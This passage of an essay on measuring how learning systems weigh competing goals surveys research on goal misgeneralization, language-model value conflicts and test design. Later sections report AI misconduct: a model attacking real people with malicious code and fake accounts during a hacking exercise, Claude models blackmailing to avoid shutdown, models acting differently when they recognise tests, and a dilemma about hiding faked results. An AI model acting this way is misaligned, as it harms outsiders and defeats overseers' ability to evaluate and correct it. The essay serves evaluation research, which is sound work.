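With a complexity difference of 10 and an error difference of 0.001, the simpler solution is favoured until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples. With an error difference of 0.0001, it is favoured until about 1.4 million. If the two solutions have equal error, as in CoinRun, the simpler one stays favoured however many examples the learner sees. The odds in its favour grow as *n* to the power Δλ, so more data of the same kind strengthen the preference for it.

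Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to AI systems that learn from large bodies of examples and instructions. Even if following the instructions perfectly would give the lowest error, a system with limited data could instead learn a simpler shortcut that works on most examples. The result is a proof of concept, because developers train networks with gradient descent, which takes small steps to reduce the error and does not follow the Bayesian formula exactly.

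In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested its predictions on a mouse looking for cheese in an open grid of 121 squares. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. It then learned to head for the corner, taking a shortest route through the cheese if there was one. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average complexity estimates for these stages were 28, 126 and 329.

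If an engineer had stopped training in the second stage, the mouse would have sought the corner, even though most episodes rewarded it for going elsewhere. The mouse never learned to seek cheese elsewhere when the cheese was always in the corner, and the corner-seeking stages did not appear when the cheese was always placed at random. Elliott and colleagues found the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising complexity, but it is still unclear how closely gradient descent follows the Bayesian theory.

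### How training history divides the credit

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from what it had been trained on. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object, and some mazes contained a distractor that gave no reward. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been a training goal.

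The preferences were fairly coherent, although training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarding objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Their model of how these preferences form treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both until the sum reaches a target, and features that the network learns faster gain more. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 1 and the network learns crosses three times as fast as any colour. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 0.75 and "red" 0.25. The reward determines only the sum, so the split comes entirely from the learning speeds.

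If the same agent next trains on a black cross, "cross" already supplies 0.75 of the target. Black gains only a quarter of the missing 0.25, or about 0.06, whereas it would gain 0.25 in an agent trained on the black cross from the start. Brown and Young saw this kind of inhibition in their agents. Values from the first stage also tended to persist after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

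The full model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives tested. This favours the view that inductive bias makes goals partly predictable, at least in these mazes. However, each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same network design and training algorithm.

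### Training on levels with the most regret

Designers may not know which substitute goal their network will favour, or which levels would expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposed searching for those levels automatically. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on a level. For an agent that runs to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so a search for high regret will tend to find the levels where the two goals conflict.

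They proved two results, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. The first assumes that ordinary training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the substitute goal loses nothing on levels where the goals agree and at most 1 on the others. If the goals conflict on a share ε or less of levels, its average loss is at most ε, so training may produce it. The second result is that training to minimise the largest regret on any level rules this out. An ideal policy has zero regret everywhere because it can observe which level it is in, so a policy within ε of the ideal loses at most ε on any level or mixture of levels.

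The experiments used three grid games, one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels where the goals conflicted from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew levels at random. One regret-based method stored high-regret levels and trained on them repeatedly, and a more advanced one also made edited copies of them.

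Ordinary training produced the intended goal only when conflicts appeared in about 10% of levels in the corner game and the keys game, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower percentages. The editing method, when it used the exact best return for each level, was highly robust in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. The edits in these experiments could not add a conflict to a level that had none. In a separate test, edits that could do so prevented the failure even when none of the original levels contained a conflict.

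In practice, a designer usually has to estimate the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried using the highest return the agent had achieved on a level as the estimate. In the keys game, agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and understated the agent's regret on those levels. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

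Their approach also needs a reward that is correct on the unusual levels. CoinRun has one, because reaching the coin gives the reward wherever the coin is. For the maze with the yellow line, someone must first decide whether the agent should prefer a yellow gem or a red line.

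## Language models that must choose between values

Most requests to a language model don't require a choice between values. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, one answer can be true, useful, polite and safe. A model that gave most weight to pleasing the user would write much the same answer as one that gave most weight to accuracy, so the answer is little evidence of which value a model puts first. CoinRun's training levels had the same ambiguity, because the coin was at the end of the level.

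To learn a model's priorities, a researcher needs requests where the values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who will address a company's board in 30 minutes. She wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will save 50% on IT costs. The table shows three possible replies, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

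| Reply | Follows instructions | Honesty | Best if the weight on instructions is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the promise as asked | 1 | 0.1 | above 0.67 |
| Writes a punchy paragraph that calls 50% a target | 0.7 | 0.7 | between 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Declines and explains why | 0.1 | 1 | below 0.33 |

The compromise is best across a third of the possible weights, so two models with quite different priorities may give the same reply even to this request. If the researcher allowed only the first and last replies, the model's choice would show whether its weight was above or below 0.5. But she would not learn whether it could find the compromise, which is often the best reply in ordinary use.

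### Requests written to create a conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues let the models answer freely. They started from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests that required balancing the two values. They then had each request rewritten in two versions, one favouring each value, because neutral requests often put little pressure on the model. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough to analyse.

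Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Asking a model to grade answers directly with numbers tends to give inconsistent results, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale for each request. The scale described possible answers, from one that strongly opposed a given value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6), and the researchers used it to classify the real answers. They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

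At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. No two models disagreed significantly on the remaining requests, roughly a quarter of the total, even though every request was meant to create a conflict between values.

The researchers compared the models' priorities by having Claude 4 Opus list the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, then counting those values in 26 categories. The most common were ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity for Claude models, efficiency and technical excellence for OpenAI's models, and emotional depth for Gemini and Grok. Business effectiveness differed less clearly by company, but some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. These counts measure emphasis rather than weight, since a model can mention ethics in every answer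 and still do whatever the user asks.

The priorities the developers intended are harder to determine. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three models judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48% of the answers non-compliant, and the other two judges about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance at these rates. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy.

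Sometimes every available answer breaks a rule. All five of OpenAI's models failed the compliance check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues traced some of these failures to contradictions in the rules, such as the one between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information. A test can measure a model's priorities in such cases, but there is no single intended weighting to compare them with.

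### Stated values and chosen actions

Another kind of test makes the model choose between two actions, with no compromise available. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each question into ten detailed dilemmas, then sampled 3,000 of these to make a dataset called AIRiskDilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system has been faking some of its results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model being tested must decide whether to hide the faking in its report.

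LitmusValues, a method for ranking values, uses 16 classes of value drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified which values supported each of the two actions a model could choose. When the model chooses an action, the values behind it count as winning against the values behind the other. These wins and losses determine each value's Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, and so its place in the ranking.

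The leading models all ranked privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it tenth and eleventh. This difference affected their choices in a dilemma about a writing teacher who is told to assess only technique and finds a coded plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek reported the plea to a human overseer, and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

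One weakness of the ranking is that it credits every value that supports the chosen action. If privacy and truthfulness usually support the same action, a model whose choices depend only on truthfulness will seem to give weight to privacy too. Roadworld's algorithm failed to distinguish fuel from travel time for a similar reason.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which value in every possible pair mattered more, using five wordings of the question. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but first when they chose between actions. The rank correlation between the stated and chosen orders was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, unrelated rankings often produce correlations of this size, so the negative signs mean little, but the stated rankings did not help predict the choices.

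The rankings based on choices were also more consistent than those based on the direct question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's choice-based rankings scored 0.76 across five contexts, such as healthcare and education, while its rankings from five wordings of the direct question scored 0.55. For GPT-4o, the scores were closer, at 0.69 and 0.63. Giving reasoning models more time to think changed the rankings little, and using a larger model also made little difference in most model families.

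Chiu and colleagues call the choices "revealed preferences", a term economists use for the preferences people show through their actual purchases. The model, however, is answering a question about an imagined situation. The paper offers two kinds of evidence on whether its answers predict anything else.

Some values are associated with risky actions. An action supported by truthfulness was 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, while one supported by creativity was 2.89 times as likely. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks of each action, so part of the association may come from how it labelled them.

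The second, more independent kind of evidence comes from comparing 28 models' value ratings with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety, where chance would produce about one. Higher ratings for privacy went with safer behaviour (0.51), and higher ratings for care with less safe behaviour (−0.48). This is moderate evidence that the rankings predict something outside the dilemmas. A company's safety training may raise a model's HarmBench score and also change its choices in dilemmas, so the correlations don't show that caring causes harm. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

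### From choices to longer answers

Users mostly read a model's longer answers, which may not follow the priorities it shows in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested five small open models, each before and after alignment training. The models first chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred most.

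Nair and Wang turned the choices into a ranking of 301 values using an algorithm designed to rate individual players in team games. The algorithm divides credit for a win among the members of the winning side, which partly addresses the problem with shared wins in LitmusValues. For the longer answers, GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher.

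The two rankings were only weakly correlated. Alignment training made them somewhat more similar, but rankings from 5 arguments agreed poorly even with rankings from 10 or 20. The models were even less consistent on broad social questions, such as those about crime and technology.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. If repeating each test produces a ranking that correlates at only 0.5 with the first, the rankings from the two tests will correlate at no more than about 0.5 with each other, even if the underlying priorities are identical. One of the five models, OLMo, was inconsistent when Nair and Wang repeated the long-answer test, and they suggest that this may explain its weak correlation between formats. The order of arguments is also an uncertain measure of priority, because a writer may put an argument first to make an essay flow. The result is a good reason not to infer a small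 model's ranking in one format from its ranking in another, but it is weaker evidence that the model's priorities really change.

In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a blogger named Tim tried to predict models' free-form answers from their other free-form answers. He used 43,960 requests on which the twelve models had disagreed strongly, and treated each as a contest between its two values. He fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, with an extra term for requests slanted towards one value. The fitted scores predicted the winner in unseen contests 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 62.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, compared with 50% for guessing.

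This evaluation was only in-distribution, so Tim also ran a harder test, in which an automated auditor held longer conversations with four models and graded how they balanced 20 pairs of values. The original scores predicted better than chance which value each model would favour. However, this was a favourable case, because he had chosen models whose priorities were easy to predict and pairs where he expected clear preferences. Predictions were worse for GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores for the tested pairs were closer together. For example, under the fitted scores, GPT-4.1-mini should favour "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint" 85% of the time, while Grok 4 should do so nearly always.

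Tim also checked whether the rankings could predict refusals. He wrote borderline requests, then added details that appealed to a model's highest-ranked values. This generally had no effect, and the one exception, for Grok 4, could have been chance. He suggested that training may give models something like firm rules about refusals, which override other values. But some of the additions barely changed what answering would achieve. In one, meant to appeal to "academic excellence", a user who wanted insults about women drivers also boasted about doing well in a calculus exam, but answering would not have served academic excellence any better than before.

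### Roles, pressure and wording

Newer models also shift their priorities with the situation. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which arranges them in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. They took 12 conflicting pairs and wrote three scenarios for each. GPT-4o filled in the details to make 1,440 questions, and later scored how strongly the answers expressed each value on a scale from 1 to 6. Its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

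The models first completed a standard questionnaire, rating short descriptions of people who held various values, with no conflict between values. In the scenarios that followed, benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, by 0.64 and 0.78 points on average relative to the other values. Conformity lost 0.99 points, and universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, lost 0.53.

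The models' priorities changed again when the researchers told them that delay would cause a systemic failure and that they had to choose one side immediately. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average. Tradition lost 0.54 of what it had gained, and conformity recovered 0.33.

The largest changes came from giving the models a role. In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, and a model might argue as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of ten values and ten models, a role that favoured a value raised its score above the neutral level and a role that opposed it lowered the score. The average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as supreme, that value always ranked first, even if it had ranked last before.

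The role results may show only that the models follow instructions, not that their values changed. In a separate test, the researchers invited each model to criticise a value or to affirm it. All ten models remained neutral or favourable towards self-direction and universalism even when asked to criticise them. On average, the models remained slightly negative about power even when asked to affirm it, although an instruction could make power their top priority.

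### Fixed weights or weights that depend on context

If a model's priorities depend on the role, the wording and the urgency of a request, as these results suggest, it may have no fixed weighting to measure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues argue for describing a model's values as a range of possible priorities, some of which a given context brings out. Tim likewise warns that his method assumes preferences don't depend on context, which may be false for language models.

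A model with fixed weights can still choose differently when the facts change. Suppose it gives security a weight of 0.4 and freedom 0.6. Rejecting the surveillance proposal scores 0.5 for freedom and nothing for security, for a weighted total of 0.30. Approving it scores nothing for freedom. If the threat is modest, approval scores 0.5 for security, for a total of 0.20, and the model rejects the proposal. If the threat is grave, approval scores 1 for security, for a total of 0.40, and the same model approves. A warning of systemic failure may raise the stakes for security in this way, so the shift under pressure doesn't prove that any weight changed.

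A better test of the objection changes something that should not affect the model's choice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude. They suggest that under another name the model relied less on the character it had learned in safety training and more on the way AIs behave in stories. A fixed weighting of the outcomes would not explain this, because changing the name did not change the outcomes.

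The weights could instead depend on the context, as ArmoRM's depend on the prompt. This makes the description more accurate but harder to test. If the weights can change freely from one request to the next, they can fit any behaviour and predict nothing, so they are useful only if the changes follow a pattern.

The changes in the models' priorities show some sign of a pattern. When the ten models moved from the questionnaire to the scenarios, an average of 7.8 changed their priority for a given value in the same direction. If each had moved at random, the average majority would have been 6.2. A ranking fitted to some requests also predicted responses to others quite well for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did much worse for o3 and o4-mini, which could mean that their priorities depend more on context or that they are nearly indifferent between many of the values. For some models, a single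 weighting is therefore a fair summary over some range of requests, much like the weights that Hoffman fitted to clinicians' judgments, but it may not remain so when the model has tools and a task to finish.

### An agent that did what it called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

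UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The model might well have got a good score on a multiple-choice test about the same situations.

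The gap could have at least two causes. Mythos 5 may give too little weight to avoiding harm when it has a task to complete. Or it may weigh the two acceptably but have mistaken beliefs, like the driver who overestimates city traffic. While working on the task, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

Two findings count against the second explanation. UK AISI found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, which makes them look more like excuses. Neither finding is conclusive, because a model that suspects a simulation may not believe what it is told about the target, and it may sincerely believe its own invalid reasons.

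### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse because it thinks no one will get hurt, as Mythos 5 perhaps did, or better because it expects someone to be checking. Researchers therefore can't correct for this suspicion by assuming that it always shifts the results in the same direction.

Models that recognise tests are also harder to compare. Suppose two models both attack in 20% of the runs where they don't recognise the test, and never where they do. If the older model recognises 20% of the tests and the newer one 80%, their observed attack rates will be 16% and 4%. The newer model will look four times as safe, although the two would behave identically in real use.

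In one case of this kind, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replayed scenario, and they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. To settle this, researchers would need to know how the newer models behave when they don't suspect a test, and what a model writes is an imperfect guide to whether it suspects one.

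Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. If evaluators discarded such runs, they could excuse bad behaviour on weak grounds. The advice doesn't help with good behaviour, because good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

UK AISI has also tested models in 297 scenarios where they work as research agents inside AI companies, including some where the research would threaten the tested model's continued operation. It advises caution in interpreting the results, partly because the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

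### When the test becomes the training target

When a test exposes a bad priority, the obvious remedy is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues tried this at Anthropic after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. They used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the test, so the models could not have read about it. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

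| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the second kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. To get examples that also included explanations, the researchers gave the AI extra instructions about ethics when it wrote its responses, then removed those instructions before training. In the last dataset, which was the least like the test, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave advice rather than acting itself. This dataset matched the best result with about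 one twenty-eighth of the data.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. A model trained on data that skipped this step misbehaved 19% of the time.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It was trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods.

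Training on principles also helped when the training material contained no dilemmas like those in the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training a model directly on cases like those in a value test removes the connection between its score and the priorities the test was supposed to measure. Suppose a model with the intended priorities passes each case 97% of the time and a rival passes 78% of the time. If the cases are independent, 20 passes in a row are about 78 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If the developers then train the rival on similar cases until it also passes 97% of the time, the same record is equally likely from either model, even if the rival behaves as badly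 as before everywhere else. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, but they accept it for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to one particular trick, where the test covers nearly everything that matters.

The advice dataset partly shares this problem. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data and used the blackmail and sabotage scenarios to see which worked best, so the test influenced the training even though its cases never appeared in the advice. A very low score on those scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on a test that played no part in the choice. The separate audits are better evidence, but they also cover a limited set of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

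## How to build a test that separates two weightings

In all seven cases, people had an ordinary measure of success that told them little about the weights.

| Case | What moved together | Ordinary evaluation | What exposed the difference | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | Test scores and grades | Validity of 0.48 with equal weights, 0.54 with the best | Comparing the two rankings pair by pair | 11% of the validity and the order of about 15% of pairs |
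| Denver's ammunition | Low injury and safety of bystanders, both opposed to stopping effectiveness | New bullet better than the old one on every attribute | Comparing the three best bullets at different weights | 35% of the attainable value, if the right weight on stopping was 0.7 |
| Roadworld | Fuel use and travel time | No errors in the chosen routes | Comparing the learned weights with the known ones | Almost nothing on the old map, 11% of an average trip's cost on one invented detour |
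| Image classifiers | Features such as shape and background | 75.9% accuracy, with copies 0.1 points apart | Pixelated photographs | About 11 points between the best and worst of 50 copies |
| Reward models | Truthfulness and instruction-following | 71.4% accuracy, with copies 0.8 points apart | Choosing among 64 summaries | About a quarter of the apparent improvement |
| CoinRun | The coin and the end of the level | Skilled play on familiar levels | Moving the coin | About 41% of the moved coins |
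| Language models | Helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm, in most requests | Mythos 5 said that attacks would harm people | A hacking exercise with internet access | Nine of 43 runs affected outsiders |

The losses are in different units, so the last column doesn't show which case was worst. The cases also need different remedies. More students would have helped an admissions committee estimate its weights, but more CoinRun levels from the same generator would have changed nothing. Denver's analysts could work out the effect of any weights from a list of three bullets, but an image classifier has no list of attributes, so engineers compare copies of it instead. Optimising against a reward model produces new cases that a fixed test set may not contain, and a language model may have no single weighting to find.

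In most of the cases, the difference appeared when two considerations that usually went together no longer did. A designer can create such a case deliberately, before one arises in use.

### Choosing the rivals and the trades

No test can exclude every other weighting, so the designer starts by choosing the rivals worth excluding. Good candidates are weightings that fit the existing evidence about as well as the intended one, and likely mistakes such as equal weights, a reversed order of importance or a weight of zero. The designer can use McClelland's procedure to calculate how much value would be lost by using each rival on the options the system will face, and drop the rivals that would lose little. McClelland noted that the tolerable loss depends on the quality of the data. Even a 20% loss may be unimportant if the measurements of the attributes are very unreliable.

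Next, the test designer looks for pairs of options on which the remaining rival weightings differ from the intended one. For each pair, she subtracts one option's attributes from the other's, multiplies the differences by each set of weights, and adds up the results. If the total is positive under one weighting and negative under the other, the two weightings rank the options differently.

Suppose the intended weights on two attributes are 0.75 and 0.25, and the rival is equal weights. One unit of the first attribute is worth three units of the second under the intended weights, but one unit under equal weights. The designer therefore needs two options that trade one unit of the first attribute for between one and three units of the second. For example, option A could have one more unit of the first attribute, and option B two more units of the second. The intended weights favour A by 0.75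 to 0.50, and equal weights favour B by 1.00 to 0.50.

| Units of the second attribute offered for one of the first | Choice at 0.75 / 0.25 | Choice at 0.5 / 0.5 | Regret if equal weights choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |
| 1.2 | Refuse | Accept | 0.45 |
| 2 | Refuse | Accept | 0.25 |
| 2.8 | Refuse | Accept | 0.05 |
| 4 | Accept | Accept | 0 |

The offer with the most regret is not always the best test. At 1.2 units, a system with equal weights only slightly prefers to accept, by 0.60 to 0.50, so a little noise could make it refuse. At about 1.67 units, the two weightings favour opposite choices, each by a third of a point. The designer can also enlarge the trade. Replacing one unit against two with three against six keeps the rate at two but triples both gaps.

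The existing options may not include a trade between the two values whose weights are being compared. McClelland describes a Massachusetts school board with six ways to divide a fixed budget between language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The correlations between subjects averaged −0.33 and ranged from −0.96 to +0.73. Choices among those six budgets would reveal little about the relative weights of two subjects whose funding rose and fell together. An analyst would have to invent a budget that moved money from one to the other.

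The two options should differ in the values being tested and match in every other way that might affect the choice. To test how a model trades honesty against helpfulness, for example, a designer should make the two answers equally long and equally polite. The model's choice then gives direct evidence of how it weighs the two values.

She then weights each disagreement by its regret and by how often the case will arise in use. Suppose one rival differs from the intended weighting in 15% of cases and loses 0.02 points each time, while another differs in 1% of cases but loses a whole point each time. Their average losses are 0.003 and 0.01 points per case. Counting disagreements alone would make the second rival look better, even though it loses over three times as much on average.

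### Narrowing the ratio by halving

A designer who wants to estimate the weights, rather than rule out one rival, can choose each offer based on the last answer. Suppose she knows only that the system requires between one and 16 units of the second attribute to give up one unit of the first. The true rate is three, which corresponds to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. She sets each offer at the geometric mean of the current range's endpoints, so either answer halves the range on a ratio scale.

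| Offer | Answer | Rates still possible | Weights still possible on the first attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 16 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| 4 | Accept | 1 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| 2 | Refuse | 2 to 4 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| 2.83 | Refuse | 2.83 to 4 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| 3.36 | Accept | 2.83 to 3.36 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| 3.08 | Accept | 2.83 to 3.08 | 0.74 to 0.76 |

Ten answers would determine the rate to within 0.3%. With five attributes, she would need 20 questions to measure four of them against the fifth at the precision in the table.

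The method assumes that the rate is the same everywhere. If the system gives extra speed less weight when speed is already high, the rate will depend on where the trade starts, and she will have to repeat the series from several starting points. Halving also depends on correct answers, because one early mistake permanently confines the search to the wrong half. If each answer is right 70% of the time, she would have to ask each question 15 times and use the majority answer to reach 95% accuracy per question. Answers to the later questions will probably be less reliable, because those questions are closer to a tie.

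### How many comparisons it takes

Deciding between two specific weightings takes fewer answers. Suppose that on a discriminating comparison, the system's answer fits its true weighting 70% of the time. An answer that fits the intended weights is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely from a system that has those weights as from one with the rival's. It multiplies the odds in favour of the intended weights by 2.33, and an answer that fits the rival divides them by the same number. The average gain per comparison, measured in logarithms, is

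(0.7 − 0.3) × ln 2.33 = 0.339.

Starting from even odds, the designer reaches 19 to 1 when the total is ln 19, or 2.944. This takes about nine comparisons on average (2.944 / 0.339 = 8.7).

If she used random pairs of options instead, equal weights and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would disagree on only about 14.8% of them, so she would need 8.7 / 0.148, or about 59 pairs.

| Answers that fit the true weighting | Discriminating comparisons needed | Random pairs needed |
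|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 246 |
| 70% | 9 | 59 |
| 80% | 4 | 24 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 |

These figures are averages. In a test of nine comparisons, the odds reach 19 to 1 only if at least seven answers fit the true weighting, which happens 46% of the time. A better test continues until one weighting leads by four answers, which corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1. With 70% reliability, this also takes about nine comparisons on average and picks the right weighting 97% of the time.

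The calculation assumes that one of the two weightings is correct, that they are equally likely at the start, and that errors are independent. Asking the same question nine times may produce the same mistake nine times, so the designer should vary the wording and the setting.

It also assumes that every answer is equally reliable, which makes random pairs look more informative than they are. As with the graduate applicants, the pairs where the two weightings disagree are mostly near ties. If reliability in those pairs fell to 60%, she would need 246 random pairs instead of 59. When reliability depends on the size of the gap, pairs where the weightings agree are also slightly informative, because the weightings predict different error rates there, but random pairs would still be a slow way to tell the weightings apart.

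### Questions chosen by a program

A designer can find good trades by hand when there are two attributes, but may need a program to search for them when there are many. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues built such a program in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). It shows a person two short simulated drives from the same starting position and asks which she prefers. The program keeps a sample of weightings she might have, and each answer lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite choice.

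The program constructs the next pair of drives to remove as much of the remaining probability as it can, even if the person choosing between them gives the less helpful answer. So it looks for a pair on which the candidate weightings are about evenly split, which extends halving to several attributes. Both drives must be physically possible for the car. The method can present dilemmas that ordinary driving records rarely contain, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

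Sadigh and colleagues tested a program that selects questions by how informative they are. They first used a simulated person whose choices depended on five attributes, including speed and distance from other cars. The program approached her true weights faster than one that didn't select questions this way and one that picked from a fixed list. In a small study, real people each answered ten questions and tended to prefer the drives based on the weights learned from their answers. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can tell one person's priorities from another's. The researchers attributed the similarity to the limited set of attributes and the simulator.

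Their rule for choosing questions also has a flaw. If the two drives are identical, every weighting predicts a 50% chance of either answer. The rule counts this as a perfectly even split, although the answer would reveal nothing. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, reports that the rule often produces pairs whose two options are very similar.

A rule based on information gain avoids the problem. It takes the uncertainty about the person's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program already knew her weights:

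gain = *H*(answer) − average over weightings of *H*(answer given the weighting).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For identical drives, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. For the trade of one unit against two, with two equally likely weightings and 70% reliability, the gain is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits.

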